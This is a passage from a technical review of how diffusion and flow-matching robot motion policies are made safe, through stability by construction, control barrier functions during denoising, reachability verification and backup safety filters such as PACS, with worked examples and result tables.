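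### Motions that are stable by construction

Pérez-Dattari, Leiva and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Dynamics Flow*, restrict what the policy can generate. Their Stable Flow Matching Dynamical Systems use flow matching to choose a velocity at each state. An invertible neural network $\psi$ maps the state to new coordinates, in which $V$ is simply the squared distance to the target $x^*$:

$$V(x)=\lVert\psi(x)-\psi(x^*)\rVert^2$$

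At every state, the velocities that reduce $V$ fill half of the velocity space. The hard version of the method corrects the flow during generation so that the final velocity lies in that half. The policy can still generate several routes, as long as each one reduces $V$. Because $\psi$ is invertible, only the target has $V=0$, and the motion converges from every start. The soft version adds a penalty to the training loss whenever $V$ does not decrease at a sampled state.

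The proof treats time as continuous, but a computer updates the state in discrete steps. In one dimension with $V=y^2$, a velocity of −25 at $y=1$ points towards the target at 0, but a step of 0.1 seconds moves the state to −1.5, which is further away. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues therefore replace the half-space with a ball of velocities that reduce $V$ over a full step. The proof also assumes that the random noise is drawn once per trajectory, whereas in most of the experiments it was drawn again at every step. This difference is probably harmless in the hard version, because every permitted velocity reduces the same $V$.

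The table gives the share of simulated trajectories that failed to reach the target, for the same kind of model with and without the constraints.

| Task | Unconstrained | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting motions | 40.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Motions with several routes | 28.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pouring, with position and orientation | 21.4% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Chemical reaction model, 1,682 variables | 100% | 2.3% | 0% |

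Another hard variant failed in 0.044 per cent of the handwriting runs, where $\psi$ changed too sharply for the simulation to follow. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues also report that the hard version failed in fewer than 0.03 per cent of runs on the pouring task, which the table rounds to zero. The stability guaranteed by the equations therefore almost always holds in software.

The constraints made the model somewhat less accurate and much slower. On handwriting, the hard version's error was about a quarter larger than the unconstrained model's, and it produced 17 velocities per second instead of 342. To run it on a humanoid robot that inserts a cylinder into a container, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues approximated some of the derivatives, so the program on the robot was not exactly the one in the proof. The motion converged from most starting poses and after disturbances. The few failures came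 from workspace limits and the robot's collisions with its own body, neither of which the model includes. As with a diffusion planner, a separate controller must make the arm follow the generated motion.

### Proving that a learned function falls everywhere

Only the hard version has a structure that forces $V$ to decrease. Training encourages the soft version and Contractive Diffusion Policies to meet their conditions, but only at sampled points. For S²Diff, Cheng and colleagues estimated from uniformly sampled states that $V$ fails to decrease fast enough in 0.5 per cent of states for a Segway and 2.4 per cent for the F-16.

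Sampling more states would not turn such an estimate into a proof. If a million random states of the F-16 contained no violation, we could say with 95 per cent confidence that violations fill at most three millionths of the state space. But in 16 dimensions, a cube of that volume still spans 45 per cent of the range of every variable.

For simpler policies, a finite calculation can cover every state. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) describes a learned policy that blends a few linear systems:

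$$\dot x=\sum_k\gamma_k(x)A_kx,\qquad \gamma_k(x)\ge0,\quad\sum_k\gamma_k(x)=1$$

Training finds a positive definite matrix $P$ for which every $A_k^\top P+PA_k$ is negative definite. $V=x^\top Px$ then decreases at every state except the target, whatever the weights $\gamma_k$, so checking each linear system once proves stability for infinitely many states. Block and colleagues' imitation bound instead assumes that its low-level controllers stabilise the machine.

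Such a proof does not guarantee that the system avoids obstacles. The same paper includes a spiral motion that converges to its target but passes through an obstacle on the way.

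## Building safety constraints into the denoising process

Engineers can keep a motion clear of obstacles by checking the finished plan or by imposing a safety constraint at each denoising step. Constraining each step lets the network adapt the rest of the plan to every correction. Most methods that do this use control barrier functions. In tests, however, robots that followed provably safe plans still violated the constraints.

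### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $b$ is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. If the machine obeys $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, the command $u$ affects how fast $b$ changes, and the controller may use only commands for which

$$\frac{db}{dt}=\nabla b(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha(b)$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far inside the safe set $b$ may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all, so the machine cannot leave. For $\alpha(b)=\epsilon b$, the proof takes one line:

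$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\epsilon t}b\right)=e^{\epsilon t}\left(\frac{db}{dt}+\epsilon b\right)\ge0\quad\Rightarrow\quad b(t)\ge b(0)\,e^{-\epsilon t}$$

If $b(0)\ge0$, then $b$ never becomes negative.

Let $b$ be the distance to a wall in metres and $\epsilon$ be 0.5 per second. A robot that can set its speed directly may approach at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, and up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away. A car's brakes directly change only its speed, so the current command does not appear in $db/dt$. Engineers must therefore differentiate $b$ a second time, which gives a high-order barrier function. They must also account for the brakes' limits, because $b$ is a control barrier function only if every safe state has a permitted command that satisfies the inequality.

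For moving obstacles, *AegisFlow* (2026) lets the safe set change with time and treats time as an additional state. The inequality above does not include a disturbance, so a worst-case guarantee requires adding the disturbance $w$ and ensuring that the inequality holds for every $w$ in the disturbance set.

### From a noisy plan to safe waypoints

SafeDiffuser, the method of Xiao and colleagues, applies this inequality to the denoising. Now $x_k$ is the $k$-th waypoint of a partly denoised plan, and time counts denoising steps. The network proposes a change $v_k$ to each waypoint, and a quadratic program finds the closest change $\nu_k$ that satisfies the constraint:

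$$\min_{\nu}\ \sum_k\lVert\nu_k-v_k\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla b(x_k)^\top\nu_k+\epsilon\,\big(b(x_k)-\gamma\big)\ge0\ \text{ for every }k$$

The number $\gamma$ is a small safety margin. The functions $f$ and $g$ don't appear because a waypoint in the computer's memory can move in any direction. The program is therefore easy to solve, but it doesn't ensure that the robot can travel from one waypoint to the next.

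Suppose the obstacle is a circle of radius 1 around the origin, so $b=x^2+y^2-1$, and a waypoint lies inside it at (0.65, 0). At that point, $b=-0.58$ and the gradient is (1.3, 0). The network's output would move the waypoint by (0.1, 0.2). With $\epsilon=1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the horizontal part of the move must be at least 0.5875/1.3 = 0.45. The program therefore changes the move to (0.45, 0.2), which puts the waypoint outside the circle at (1.1, 0.2).

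At the centre of the circle, the gradient is zero and no move satisfies the constraint. At a distance of 0.01 from the centre, the required move is about 50 times the circle's radius. Waypoints rarely fall this close to the centre, but Xiao and colleagues' theorem assumes without proof that the program has a solution at every step.

### Reaching safety in finite time

Denoising starts from random noise, so many waypoints begin inside obstacles. If $b(0)=-1$, the one-line proof above gives only $b(t)\ge-e^{-\epsilon t}$. This bound approaches zero but never reaches it. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless claimed in their 2023 preprint that any function $\alpha$ makes the plan safe in finite time. The peer-reviewed version of 2025 repairs the proof by aiming at $b=\gamma$ instead of $b=0$. The shortfall $\gamma-b$ then shrinks exponentially, and after a time $T$

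$$b(T)\ \ge\ \gamma-\big(\gamma-b(0)\big)e^{-\epsilon T}$$

The waypoint is safe once the right-hand side is no longer negative, even if $b$ never reaches $\gamma$. From $b(0)=-1$, with $\epsilon=1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, this takes 4.6 units of time. Xiao and colleagues call this result finite-time diffusion invariance, meaning that every waypoint is safe from some denoising step onwards.

The proof sets $T$ equal to the number of denoising steps, 256 in the maze experiment, so each step counts as a full unit of time. But the derivation treats denoising as a continuous process with very small steps. If each step lasted only 0.01 units, 256 steps would last 2.56 units and the bound would end at −0.07, which is still unsafe.

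With full-length steps, the curvature of $b$ matters. Suppose a waypoint must stay inside the unit circle, so $b=1-x^2-y^2$, and starts at (2, 0). If the network proposes no change, the program moves the waypoint to $x=1.25$, then 1.02, then 0.995, so it takes three steps to get inside the circle. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that they had to enforce the constraint in at least three denoising steps, and they used ten as a precaution.

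A waypoint can also leave the safe set because of curvature. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several robots and limits the length of each step to reduce this risk. Its bound still contains an error proportional to the square of the step length, so a waypoint exactly on the boundary could end up slightly outside the safe set unless the constraint includes a margin.

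Another way to reach safety in finite time is to change $\alpha$. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025), a flow-matching method, makes the shortfall $V$ shrink at a rate of at least $\epsilon V^\rho$ with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. It reaches zero after at most

$$\frac{V(0)^{1-\rho}}{\epsilon(1-\rho)}$$

With $V(0)=1$, $\epsilon=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, this is two units of time. The exponent matters because $V^{0.5}$ is much larger than $V$ when $V$ is small.

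### Waypoints that get stuck

The program described so far is the robust-safe version of SafeDiffuser. Once a waypoint is outside an obstacle, this version keeps it outside, even if it is on the wrong side of the obstacle. The waypoint can then get stuck on the boundary while its neighbours move away. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap.

The relaxed-safe version allows but penalizes violations early in the denoising, then enforces the full constraint near the end (over the last ten steps in the maze). The time-varying version replaces $b\ge0$ with $b\ge\sigma$, where $\sigma$ starts low enough for the initial noise to satisfy the constraint and rises to zero by the last step. The plan therefore starts inside a temporarily enlarged safe set, so the proof needs no margin.

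Xiao and colleagues tested the methods 100 times in a maze with obstacles that the training data did not account for. The table gives results for the harder obstacle, where $b=-1$ at the centre. A plan counts as trapped if at least one of its waypoints is stuck.

| Method | Lowest $b$ in any run | Task score | Time per denoising step | Trapped plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no constraint | −0.894 | 1.598 | 0.006 s | – |
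| Guidance by a penalty | −0.979 | 0.384 | 0.053 s | – |
| Robust-safe | 0.010 | 1.519 | 0.106 s | 100% |
| Relaxed-safe | 0.010 | 1.557 | 0.107 s | 46% |
| Time-varying | 0.003 | 1.543 | 0.107 s | 47% |
| Relaxed-safe, constraint in last ten steps only | 0.010 | 1.527 | 0.011 s | 39% |

Replacing the general-purpose solver with a formula cuts the time to 0.007 seconds per step, almost the same as without constraints. However, the formula considers only the two constraints each waypoint comes closest to violating, so a waypoint squeezed between three obstacles could still end up inside one.

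Moving waypoints locally also works poorly when an obstacle blocks the whole route. Zhang, Li and da Silva (2026), in *Latent Barrier Steering*, tested this with new obstacles on a two-dimensional navigation task. Under the first set of obstacles, all of SafeDiffuser's plans were safe, but only 10 per cent reached the goal. Their method first adjusts a short code that determines which route the network generates, then corrects individual waypoints. All of its plans were safe and reached the goal. The adjustment took between 0.35 and 4.5 seconds, which is acceptable before a robot sets off but too slow for replanning in traffic.

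### Penalties, projections and averages

Penalty guidance, which performed worst in the maze, adds a push to each denoising step that makes violations less likely but does not rule them out. If half of a planner's trajectories collide and the penalty makes each colliding trajectory 100 times less probable relative to the safe ones, about 1 per cent of the generated trajectories will still collide. A stronger penalty lowers this figure but can also move the plan away from what the network learned, as the low task score suggests.

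Projection is a strict alternative. *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (2024) replaces the result $z$ of every denoising update by the nearest point in the allowed set $C$:

$$\Pi_C(z)=\arg\min_{y\in C}\lVert y-z\rVert^2$$

Projection moves the plan to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints after each denoising step. If the solver finds such a point, the plan satisfies the constraints after every step. The nearest point may be hard to find because the space around an obstacle is not convex, and a plan through the obstacle's centre has equally near points on both sides. Projection also tends to leave plans on the boundary, where a small tracking error is enough to cause a violation.

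Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025), avoid solving an optimisation problem at each step. They write a constraint as $g\le0$ and subtract a multiple $\lambda$ of its gradient from the denoising update. While the constraint is violated on average, $\lambda$ grows, and the push becomes stronger. With infinitely many steps, they prove, this primal-dual method converges to a local optimum that satisfies

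$$\mathbb E[g]\le0$$

This constrains only the average of $g$ across plans, so individual plans can still be unsafe. If nine plans in ten clear an obstacle by 1 metre and the tenth cuts 5 metres into it, the average is −0.4 and the constraint holds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that the stricter condition $\mathbb E[\max(g,0)]\le0$ rules out every violation. For methods that need smooth functions, they suggest replacing $\max(g,0)$ with $g/(1+e^{-g})$, but this loses the strict guarantee because the replacement can be negative, which lets safe plans offset unsafe ones. If half the plans have $g=-1$ and the other half violate the constraint with $g=0.2$, the replacement averages −0.08 and the condition is still satisfied.

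In the smaller maze, the total violation fell from 7.3 without constraints to 0.013 with the primal-dual method, while projection and SafeDiffuser had no violations. The primal-dual method took 0.0017 seconds per denoising step, compared with 0.011 for projection and 0.12 for SafeDiffuser. Much of SafeDiffuser's extra time probably comes from using a general solver instead of the formula.

### Safe waypoints and the line between them

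In the earlier example, the program moved a waypoint from (0.65, 0) to (1.1, 0.2). By symmetry, it could move the preceding waypoint from (−0.65, 0) to (−1.1, 0.2). Both new points are outside the unit circle, with $b=0.25$, so the plan satisfies SafeDiffuser's constraint. But the straight line between them passes through (0, 0.2), close to the circle's centre.

Zhang, Li and da Silva prove how large a margin would exclude this. If neighbouring waypoints are at most $\ell$ apart and $b$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, every line segment is safe when each waypoint satisfies

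$$b(x_k)\ge\frac{L\,\ell}{2}$$

This is because no point on a segment of length $\ell$ is further than $\ell/2$ from the nearer end. With $b$ measured as the distance to the circle, $L=1$, so the two waypoints, which are 2.2 apart, would need a margin of 1.1. They are only 0.118 from the circle, and at that distance the rule allows a spacing of at most 0.236. The rule is conservative, since exact geometry for a circle would allow a spacing of 1.0.

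SafeDiffuser's program does not limit the spacing between points in a plan, and a local trap produces this kind of gap. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) shows a SafeDiffuser plan cutting through the forbidden region in a task that requires avoiding both an obstacle and the maze walls. The paper's own method divides the route into short segments between fixed points and bounds the probability that a segment strays beyond its margin.

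### Safe plans that robots do not follow

Even if every segment of a plan is safe, the robot may not be able to follow the plan. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured violations in the plan and in the resulting motion. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a limit on a joint's speed, SafeDiffuser's plans had no violations, but the motion had an average violation of 0.28, compared with 2.61 without constraints.

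On a simulated swimming robot, the method with slightly unsafe plans produced safer motion. The primal-dual method's violations fell from 0.17 in the plan to 0.02 in execution, while SafeDiffuser's rose from 0 to 0.65. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues think this is because the primal-dual plans stay closer to the demonstrations, so the network that converts states into actions works more reliably.

The gap between planned and executed safety was much larger when Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) limited the height of Hopper's torso in *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*. SafeDiffuser and *SafeFlowMatcher* both produced plans that satisfied the constraint, but their violation rates in execution were 85 and 99 per cent, respectively. Ravish and colleagues, whose method constrains only the first waypoint of each plan by default, say an additional filter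 on the executed command is essential.

### Adding a vehicle's motion to the denoising

Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, simulate how a car would follow the plan and correct that motion during denoising. At each denoising step:

1. The network estimates the finished plan.
2. A tracking controller computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow it, using a bicycle model, which represents the car by one front and one rear wheel.
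3. A barrier function checks the distance to other cars. It represents each car by a line along its length, surrounded by a safety margin.
4. If the car would come too close, a quadratic program changes its speed but not its steering.
5. The method adds noise to the corrected trajectory and returns it to the network for the next denoising step.

With the steering fixed, the car cannot swerve into another lane to avoid a collision. Römer and colleagues' filter also adjusts only the speed along the path, but it does so after sampling.

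Ku and Lyu prove that a safe speed always exists, but the proof holds only if the other car is stationary, because their formula leaves out its motion. In that case, if driving on would reduce the distance between the cars too quickly, the car can stop and the distance will stop shrinking. If the other car is approaching at 10 metres per second, the distance still shrinks by 10 metres every second after the first car stops.

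The proof also assumes that the speed can change instantly. Stopping from 20 metres per second within a time step of 0.1 seconds would require a deceleration of 200 m/s², 25 times what the brakes can achieve on a dry road. Finally, the program used in the tests has slack variables, which let it violate the constraint when no solution satisfies it. The proof therefore doesn't give a worst-case guarantee for traffic.

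The test results are still impressive. Ku and Lyu selected 68 simulated traffic scenarios in which the original diffusion planner always collided.

| Method | Collision rate | Driving score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 100% | 0.00 |
| Guidance by a penalty | 74.3% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, three versions | 78.6–88.6% | 0.07–0.15 |
| Predictive control with a barrier function | 79.3% | 0.10 |
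| PC-Diffuser | 10.3% | 0.59 |
| PC-Diffuser, correction only at the last step | 16.9% | 0.47 |
| PC-Diffuser without the tracking controller | 21.3% | 0.30 |

The percentages for the competing methods match a total of 70 scenarios better than 68, so the methods may not all have been tested on exactly the same set, but that could hardly explain such a large difference. The driving score also rose on two broader sets of scenarios, from 0.83 to 0.88 on one and from 0.69 to 0.78 on the other. Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to simulated cars that sometimes surround the vehicle.

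Computing time is a more serious obstacle to using the method on the road. Correcting every denoising step takes five times as long as the original planner and yields two plans per second, so a car at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres between plans. A single correction at the end takes only 1.5 times as long as the original planner, but leads to more collisions.

### Constraining only the next step

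Jang and colleagues' SafeStreamingFlow generates one future state at a time while the machine moves, which avoids repeatedly correcting a whole plan. A simple controller computes the command that leads to this state, and an optimisation changes the command as little as possible so that a model of the machine satisfies the barrier condition. In the model, commands change velocity and velocity changes position, so a command affects position only two steps later, and the condition therefore extends two steps ahead.

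For a plan with 384 steps and 256 denoising steps, SafeDiffuser solves for 98,304 waypoint changes, while SafeStreamingFlow solves 384 problems. On Hopper, SafeStreamingFlow took 7 milliseconds per action, compared with 1,012 for SafeDiffuser, and had no violations during execution.

The table compares the methods. Its last column shows each method's computing time as a multiple of the time the same planner takes without constraints. The ranges come from different tasks and computers, so only large differences are meaningful.

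| Method | What it constrains | Model of motion in the constraint | What the proof establishes | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance by a penalty | Nothing strictly | None | No safety property | 1.2–9 |
| SafeDiffuser | Every waypoint | None | Safe waypoints by the last denoising step, if each program has a solution | About 1 with the formula, 2–360 with a solver |
| Projection | Every waypoint | None | Safe waypoints, if the solver finds an allowed point | 3–360 |
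| Primal-dual sampling | The average over plans | None | Convergence to a local optimum after infinitely many steps | 1.0–1.4 |
| *SafeFlowMatcher* | Every waypoint, with a margin | None | Safe waypoints after a known time | 3–12 |
| PC-Diffuser | Distance to other cars | Bicycle model | A safe speed exists if other cars stand still | 5 |
| SafeStreamingFlow | The next command | Position and velocity | Safe motion in the model, if each optimisation has a solution | 1.0–1.2 |

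SafeStreamingFlow's proof comes closest to a guarantee about the machine itself, but Jang and colleagues do not show that a safe command always exists. They tested the method only in simulation. In the largest maze, the optimisation sometimes found no safe command, and a few runs violated the constraint. On one racetrack, where the method generated the whole path in advance, the violation rate fell from 97 per cent without the constraint to 20 per cent with it.

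*Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (2025) closes this gap with a backup policy. While generating a plan, it simulates each command and accepts it only if the backup policy could then bring the system to a permanently safe region within a fixed time. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. The method therefore always has a safe fallback, like Römer and colleagues' filter. The proof assumes that the simulation matches the real motion, so an unmodeled gust could push the system into a state from which the backup policy can't bring it to safety.

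## Checking actions outside the policy with reachable sets and safety filters

Engineers can also check a diffusion policy's output before the machine acts on it, without changing the denoising process. The check can treat the policy as a black box, but it needs a model of the machine because it must cover every state the machine could reach, not only the intended one. Engineers must also decide what the machine does when an action fails the check.

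### Reachable sets in one dimension

The reachable set $R_t$ contains every state the machine can be in at time $t$. It begins as the set of allowed starting states, and each step produces the next set:

$$R_{t+1}=\{\,f(x,\pi(x),w):\ x\in R_t,\ w\in W\,\}$$

If every $R_t$ up to time $T$ lies inside the safe set, the system is safe until $T$ under all allowed disturbances, which is a worst-case guarantee. Exact reachable sets are rarely computable for realistic machines, so software computes an over-approximation, a larger set that contains the exact one. The machine will not hit an obstacle that lies entirely outside this larger set, but it may or may not hit one that overlaps it.

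Suppose a system follows $x'=x+u+w$, with the controller $u=-0.5x$, a disturbance $w$ between −0.1 and 0.1, and a starting state between −1 and 1. Substituting the controller gives $x'=0.5x+w$, so the reachable set shrinks to ±0.6, then ±0.4, then ±0.3, and approaches ±0.2. A cruder calculation bounds $u$ separately, between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding the worst cases gives ±1.6 after one step. This bound is too large because it combines $x=1$ with $u=0.5$, a command the controller never gives in that state. After ten steps the cruder bound is about ±69, while the true set is about ±0.2. The system never reaches a wall at 1.2, but the cruder calculation cannot prove this even for the first step.

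Verification tools for neural networks therefore track how the command depends on the state. CROWN, the method Nath and colleagues use, bounds a network's output between two linear functions of its input. If a tool proves that a network's command always lies within 0.05 of $-0.5x$, the set in the example settles at ±0.3. This slightly overestimates the reachable set but is still small enough to rule out a collision with the wall.

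In more than one dimension, the shape of the set also causes errors. Many tools enclose the set in a box aligned with the axes after every step. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box 1.41 times as wide. After eight such turns, the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) identifies this wrapping effect as a cause of rapidly compounding errors in early tools. Nath and colleagues reduce it by treating all the time steps as one long calculation.

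### Why the bounds become too loose for diffusion models

A common type of unit in a neural network outputs $\max(0,z)$. If $z$ can be anything between −1 and 1, CROWN bounds the unit's graph with one straight line above it and one below. The upper line is $(z+1)/2$, which is 0.5 too high at $z=0$. The bounds for the next layer therefore include inputs that never occur, and the excess builds up from layer to layer.

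Nath and colleagues compared tracking controllers of different sizes. Larger networks tracked better and had smaller true reachable sets, but their computed sets were larger. For a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed set expanded without limit, although the simulated trajectories stayed close together.

A diffusion policy has far more parameters, and it runs its network many times per decision, so looseness in the bound on one denoising step carries into the next. The starting noise is also an input. Because it is Gaussian, a bound must either cover arbitrarily large noise or exclude draws beyond some cutoff. Manganaris and colleagues describe diffusion models and transformers as often opaque to current analysers, though there have been first attempts to verify such networks.

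Bounding a single decision would not be enough. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that a policy can be robust at every time step and still become unsafe as errors compound. The analysis must cover the network and the machine together over many steps. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) speeds up this calculation by running it in parallel, and planners can use its bounds while they search for a motion.

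### Certifying a small controller that follows the plan

SaGe-MP, the verification method of Nath and colleagues, avoids analysing the diffusion model at all. Before the robot is in use, the method builds a library of verified plans:

1. The diffusion model generates a plan, and a quick check discards it if it hits an obstacle or misses the goal.
2. A small neural network steers the robot along the plan. Its inputs are the differences between the current state and the next few planned points.
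3. CROWN bounds every state the robot could reach at each time step, for all starting states and disturbances in stated ranges.
4. If these bounds avoid all obstacles and end inside the goal region, the plan and its bounds go into the library.

During operation, the diffusion model generates a new plan, and the robot follows the most similar plan in the library. Because every plan in the library has been verified, the model cannot make the robot follow an unverified one.

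The tracking network is small because it only has to correct local errors. For the quadcopters with known dynamics, it had two hidden layers of eight neurons each. It needed training only once. On a wheeled robot, the same network followed plans from a vision-language model, though it had not been trained on any.

A library with one plan would lose the diffusion model's ability to choose between routes. Nath and colleagues prove how many samples are enough to keep this ability when the dynamics contain no disturbance. If plans sufficiently close to a given safe plan make up a fraction $p$ of the model's output, $\ln(1/\alpha)/p$ samples include at least one of them with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For $p=0.05$ and 95 per cent probability, that is 60 samples. Taking too few samples makes the robot imitate the model less closely without making it less safe.

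In tests on the two-dimensional quadcopter, 78.5 per cent of 126 diffusion plans were safe when the quadcopter executed them without feedback, and 94.4 per cent were safe when the small network tracked them. For flow matching, the rates were 68.5 and 81.5 per cent of 108 plans. Tracking cut the share of unsafe plans by about three quarters for diffusion and about two fifths for flow matching. Verification then excludes the plans that remain unsafe, so the certified rate is 100 per cent for every start in the tested region. Unlike the other rates, which were measured in tests, this one follows from the proof and the model of the quadcopter.

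The calculation is slow compared with the motion it covers.

| System | Model of its motion | Length of the motion | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | Known equations | 10 s | 101 s |
| Wheeled robot | Neural network | 10 s | 52 s |
| Quadcopter in two dimensions | Known equations | 5 s | 123 s |
| Quadcopter in two dimensions | Neural network | 5 s | 60 s |
| Quadcopter in three dimensions | Known equations | 5 s | 2,153 s |

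The last row amounts to 36 minutes of computing for a five-second flight. Once the bounds are computed, checking them against a new arrangement of obstacles is much faster, and took 0.12 seconds in one experiment.

For the quadcopter path with seven collisions in a million simulations, the computed bounds overlapped the obstacle. The bounds are deliberately too large, so they can overlap an obstacle even when no collision is possible. Only the simulated collisions proved that the danger was real.

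SaGe-MP's guarantee depends on the equations of motion and the limits on the disturbance. When a neural network models the motion, the proof applies to that network, and it covers the real machine only if the disturbance set includes the network's errors. The guarantee also ends at the plan's last time step and does not account for a person who walks into the path. Those cases require a check while the robot is moving.

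### Keeping a backup available

A safety filter can check each proposed action by testing whether a backup policy, such as full braking, could still keep the machine safe afterward. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the recoverable set as the states from which the backup policy keeps the system in the safe set and brings it, within a time $T_B$, to a set $S_0$ where it can remain indefinitely. For a car facing a stationary obstacle, $S_0$ could contain all states in which the car is stopped and not touching anything.

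Suppose the car drives at 20 metres per second, each action chunk takes it 10 metres further, and full braking on a dry road takes 25 metres. With the obstacle 40 metres away, the filter accepts another chunk, because the chunk and the braking together take only 35 metres. After that chunk, the obstacle is 30 metres away. Another chunk followed by braking would again take 35 metres, so the filter rejects it and brakes, and the car stops 5 metres short of the obstacle.

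A filter that checked only for collisions during the next chunk would have accepted it, even though the car would then have been 20 metres from the obstacle and unable to avoid a collision.

The backup check prevents this, and the proof is by induction. The car starts in a state from which the backup works. Whenever the filter accepts an action, it has checked that the backup works from the resulting state. When it rejects an action, the car carries out the backup that the filter has already checked. The argument applies to every step, so the guarantee has no time limit, provided the model is correct.

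*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) requires the check to look further ahead than the time needed to stop under maximum braking, which for this car is 2.5 seconds on a dry road and 10 seconds on ice. A fixed backup can fail even when an escape exists, for example by braking when only swerving would help. A predictive safety filter instead searches for a new backup trajectory at every step, which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* describes as moving the computing effort from design to operation.

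Filters of this kind often intervene unnecessarily. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket, while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup was to drive to the pocket and wait. Model predictive shielding, which checks whether the backup works after one more time step, kept sending the robot back to the pocket, and the robot never reached its goal. The gatekeeper method instead searches for the longest time the original controller can continue before a switch to the backup. With gatekeeper, the robot reached its goal, and the original controller ran 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.3 per cent with shielding.

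Gatekeeper searched up to ten seconds ahead in that test, which is possible if the filter can simulate the original controller. To simulate a diffusion policy that works from camera images, the filter would also have to predict future images. Without those predictions, it can look ahead only to the end of the current action chunk, so a diffusion policy probably gains less from the method.

### Shielding every candidate plan

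*Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* applies the backup check during planning and uses no trained network. In each of 100 denoising steps, it draws 20,000 random candidate plans, simulates and shields each one using the known equations of motion, and averages the results, giving more weight to better plans. Averaging can undo the shielding. For example, if one plan passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may hit the obstacle. The method therefore shields the final plan again.

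The tests involved parking among 36 obstacles, with 100 simulated runs for each of three vehicles. The hardest cases were two models of a tractor with a trailer, which can jackknife in reverse. The method produced no violations and reached the parking space in 98 to 100 per cent of runs. When a penalty for unsafe states replaced the shield, 36 per cent of runs with the simpler tractor model ended in a violation. Planning took 0.3 to 1.6 seconds, and was slowest for the model that brakes gradually because its backup takes more steps to simulate.

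The paper defines a backup as a policy that can rescue the vehicle from every state that is currently safe. Braking cannot do this for a fast vehicle close to an obstacle. The proof holds without this property, because the shield simulates the backup from each state before accepting it. The tests simulated the vehicle with the same equations the shield used, so they show little about what happens when the model is wrong.

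### PACS: slowing down along the intended path

Römer and colleagues developed path-consistent safety filtering (PACS) for robots that work near people. The policy's action chunk becomes a series of joint positions, and PACS computes the fastest smooth motion through them that respects the robot's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). During the motion, PACS repeatedly checks whether a short continuation followed by a stop would be safe. If so, the robot continues. Otherwise, it carries out the last stop that passed the check.

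PACS decides whether the combination is safe by comparing the space the robot could occupy with the space a person could occupy. Suppose a hand is 50 centimetres from the arm, a sensor locates it to within 2 centimetres, and it moves at no more than 2 metres per second. If the robot needs 0.2 seconds to continue and stop, the hand can come 40 centimetres closer. If the arm can also move 5 centimetres towards the hand, including its tracking error, the total with the sensor error is 47 centimetres, so the check passes with 3 centimetres to spare.

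The robot never leaves the path the policy generated, and Römer and colleagues designed the policy to tolerate delays. The policy's inputs are camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so a slow or stationary robot does not produce unfamiliar inputs. By contrast, a filter that pushes the arm sideways can move it into positions absent from the demonstrations.

The tests on a real arm had 30 runs for each combination of task and policy. In the sorting task, a person took green blocks from the table while the robot collected red ones, and the robot had to stand still whenever contact was possible. The other tasks, taking a block from a moving hand and feeding with a fork, allowed contact below an energy limit. For the fork, the limit was 0.001 joules, the kinetic energy of a one-kilogram object moving at 4.5 centimetres per second. In the feeding runs reported in the table, a printed face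 with a cut-out mouth replaced the person.

| Task and policy | Success without filter | Safe success without filter | Time in violation without filter | Success with PACS, all safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion | 77% | 0% | 67% | 80% |
| Handover, diffusion | 100% | 0% | 32% | 97% |
| Handover, flow matching | 77% | 0% | 41% | 80% |
| Feeding, diffusion | 63% | 0% | 85% | 63% |
| Average | 79% | 0% | 56% | 80% |

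Every run without the filter violated the safety requirement at some point. A violation means that contact was possible while the robot had too much energy, even if the robot didn't hit anyone. Task success was nearly the same with and without the filter, so reporting it alone would have missed this difference. With PACS there were no violations in 120 runs. That result alone would only bound the failure rate at about 2.5 per cent, but the proof supports a stronger claim.

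Römer and colleagues also compared PACS with a filter based on control barrier functions (CBFs). On the real sorting task, the success rate was 43 per cent with the CBF filter and 80 per cent with PACS, because the CBF filter often pushed the arm into positions from which the policy could not recover. In simulation, the robot had to work around a moving sphere.

| Simulated task | No filter, same joint controller | CBF filter | PACS, no contact while moving |
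|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 92% | 11% | 97% |
| Moving a can | 83% | 0% | 80% |
| Fitting a nut | 34% | 0% | 30% |

Braking therefore reduced the success rate only slightly. But the original policy fitted the nut in 74 per cent of runs with its usual controller, and it lost most of that advantage when Römer and colleagues converted its hand movements into joint movements. They attribute the drop to small inaccuracies in the conversion. An engineer who adds PACS to an existing policy may see the same drop even if the filter never intervenes.

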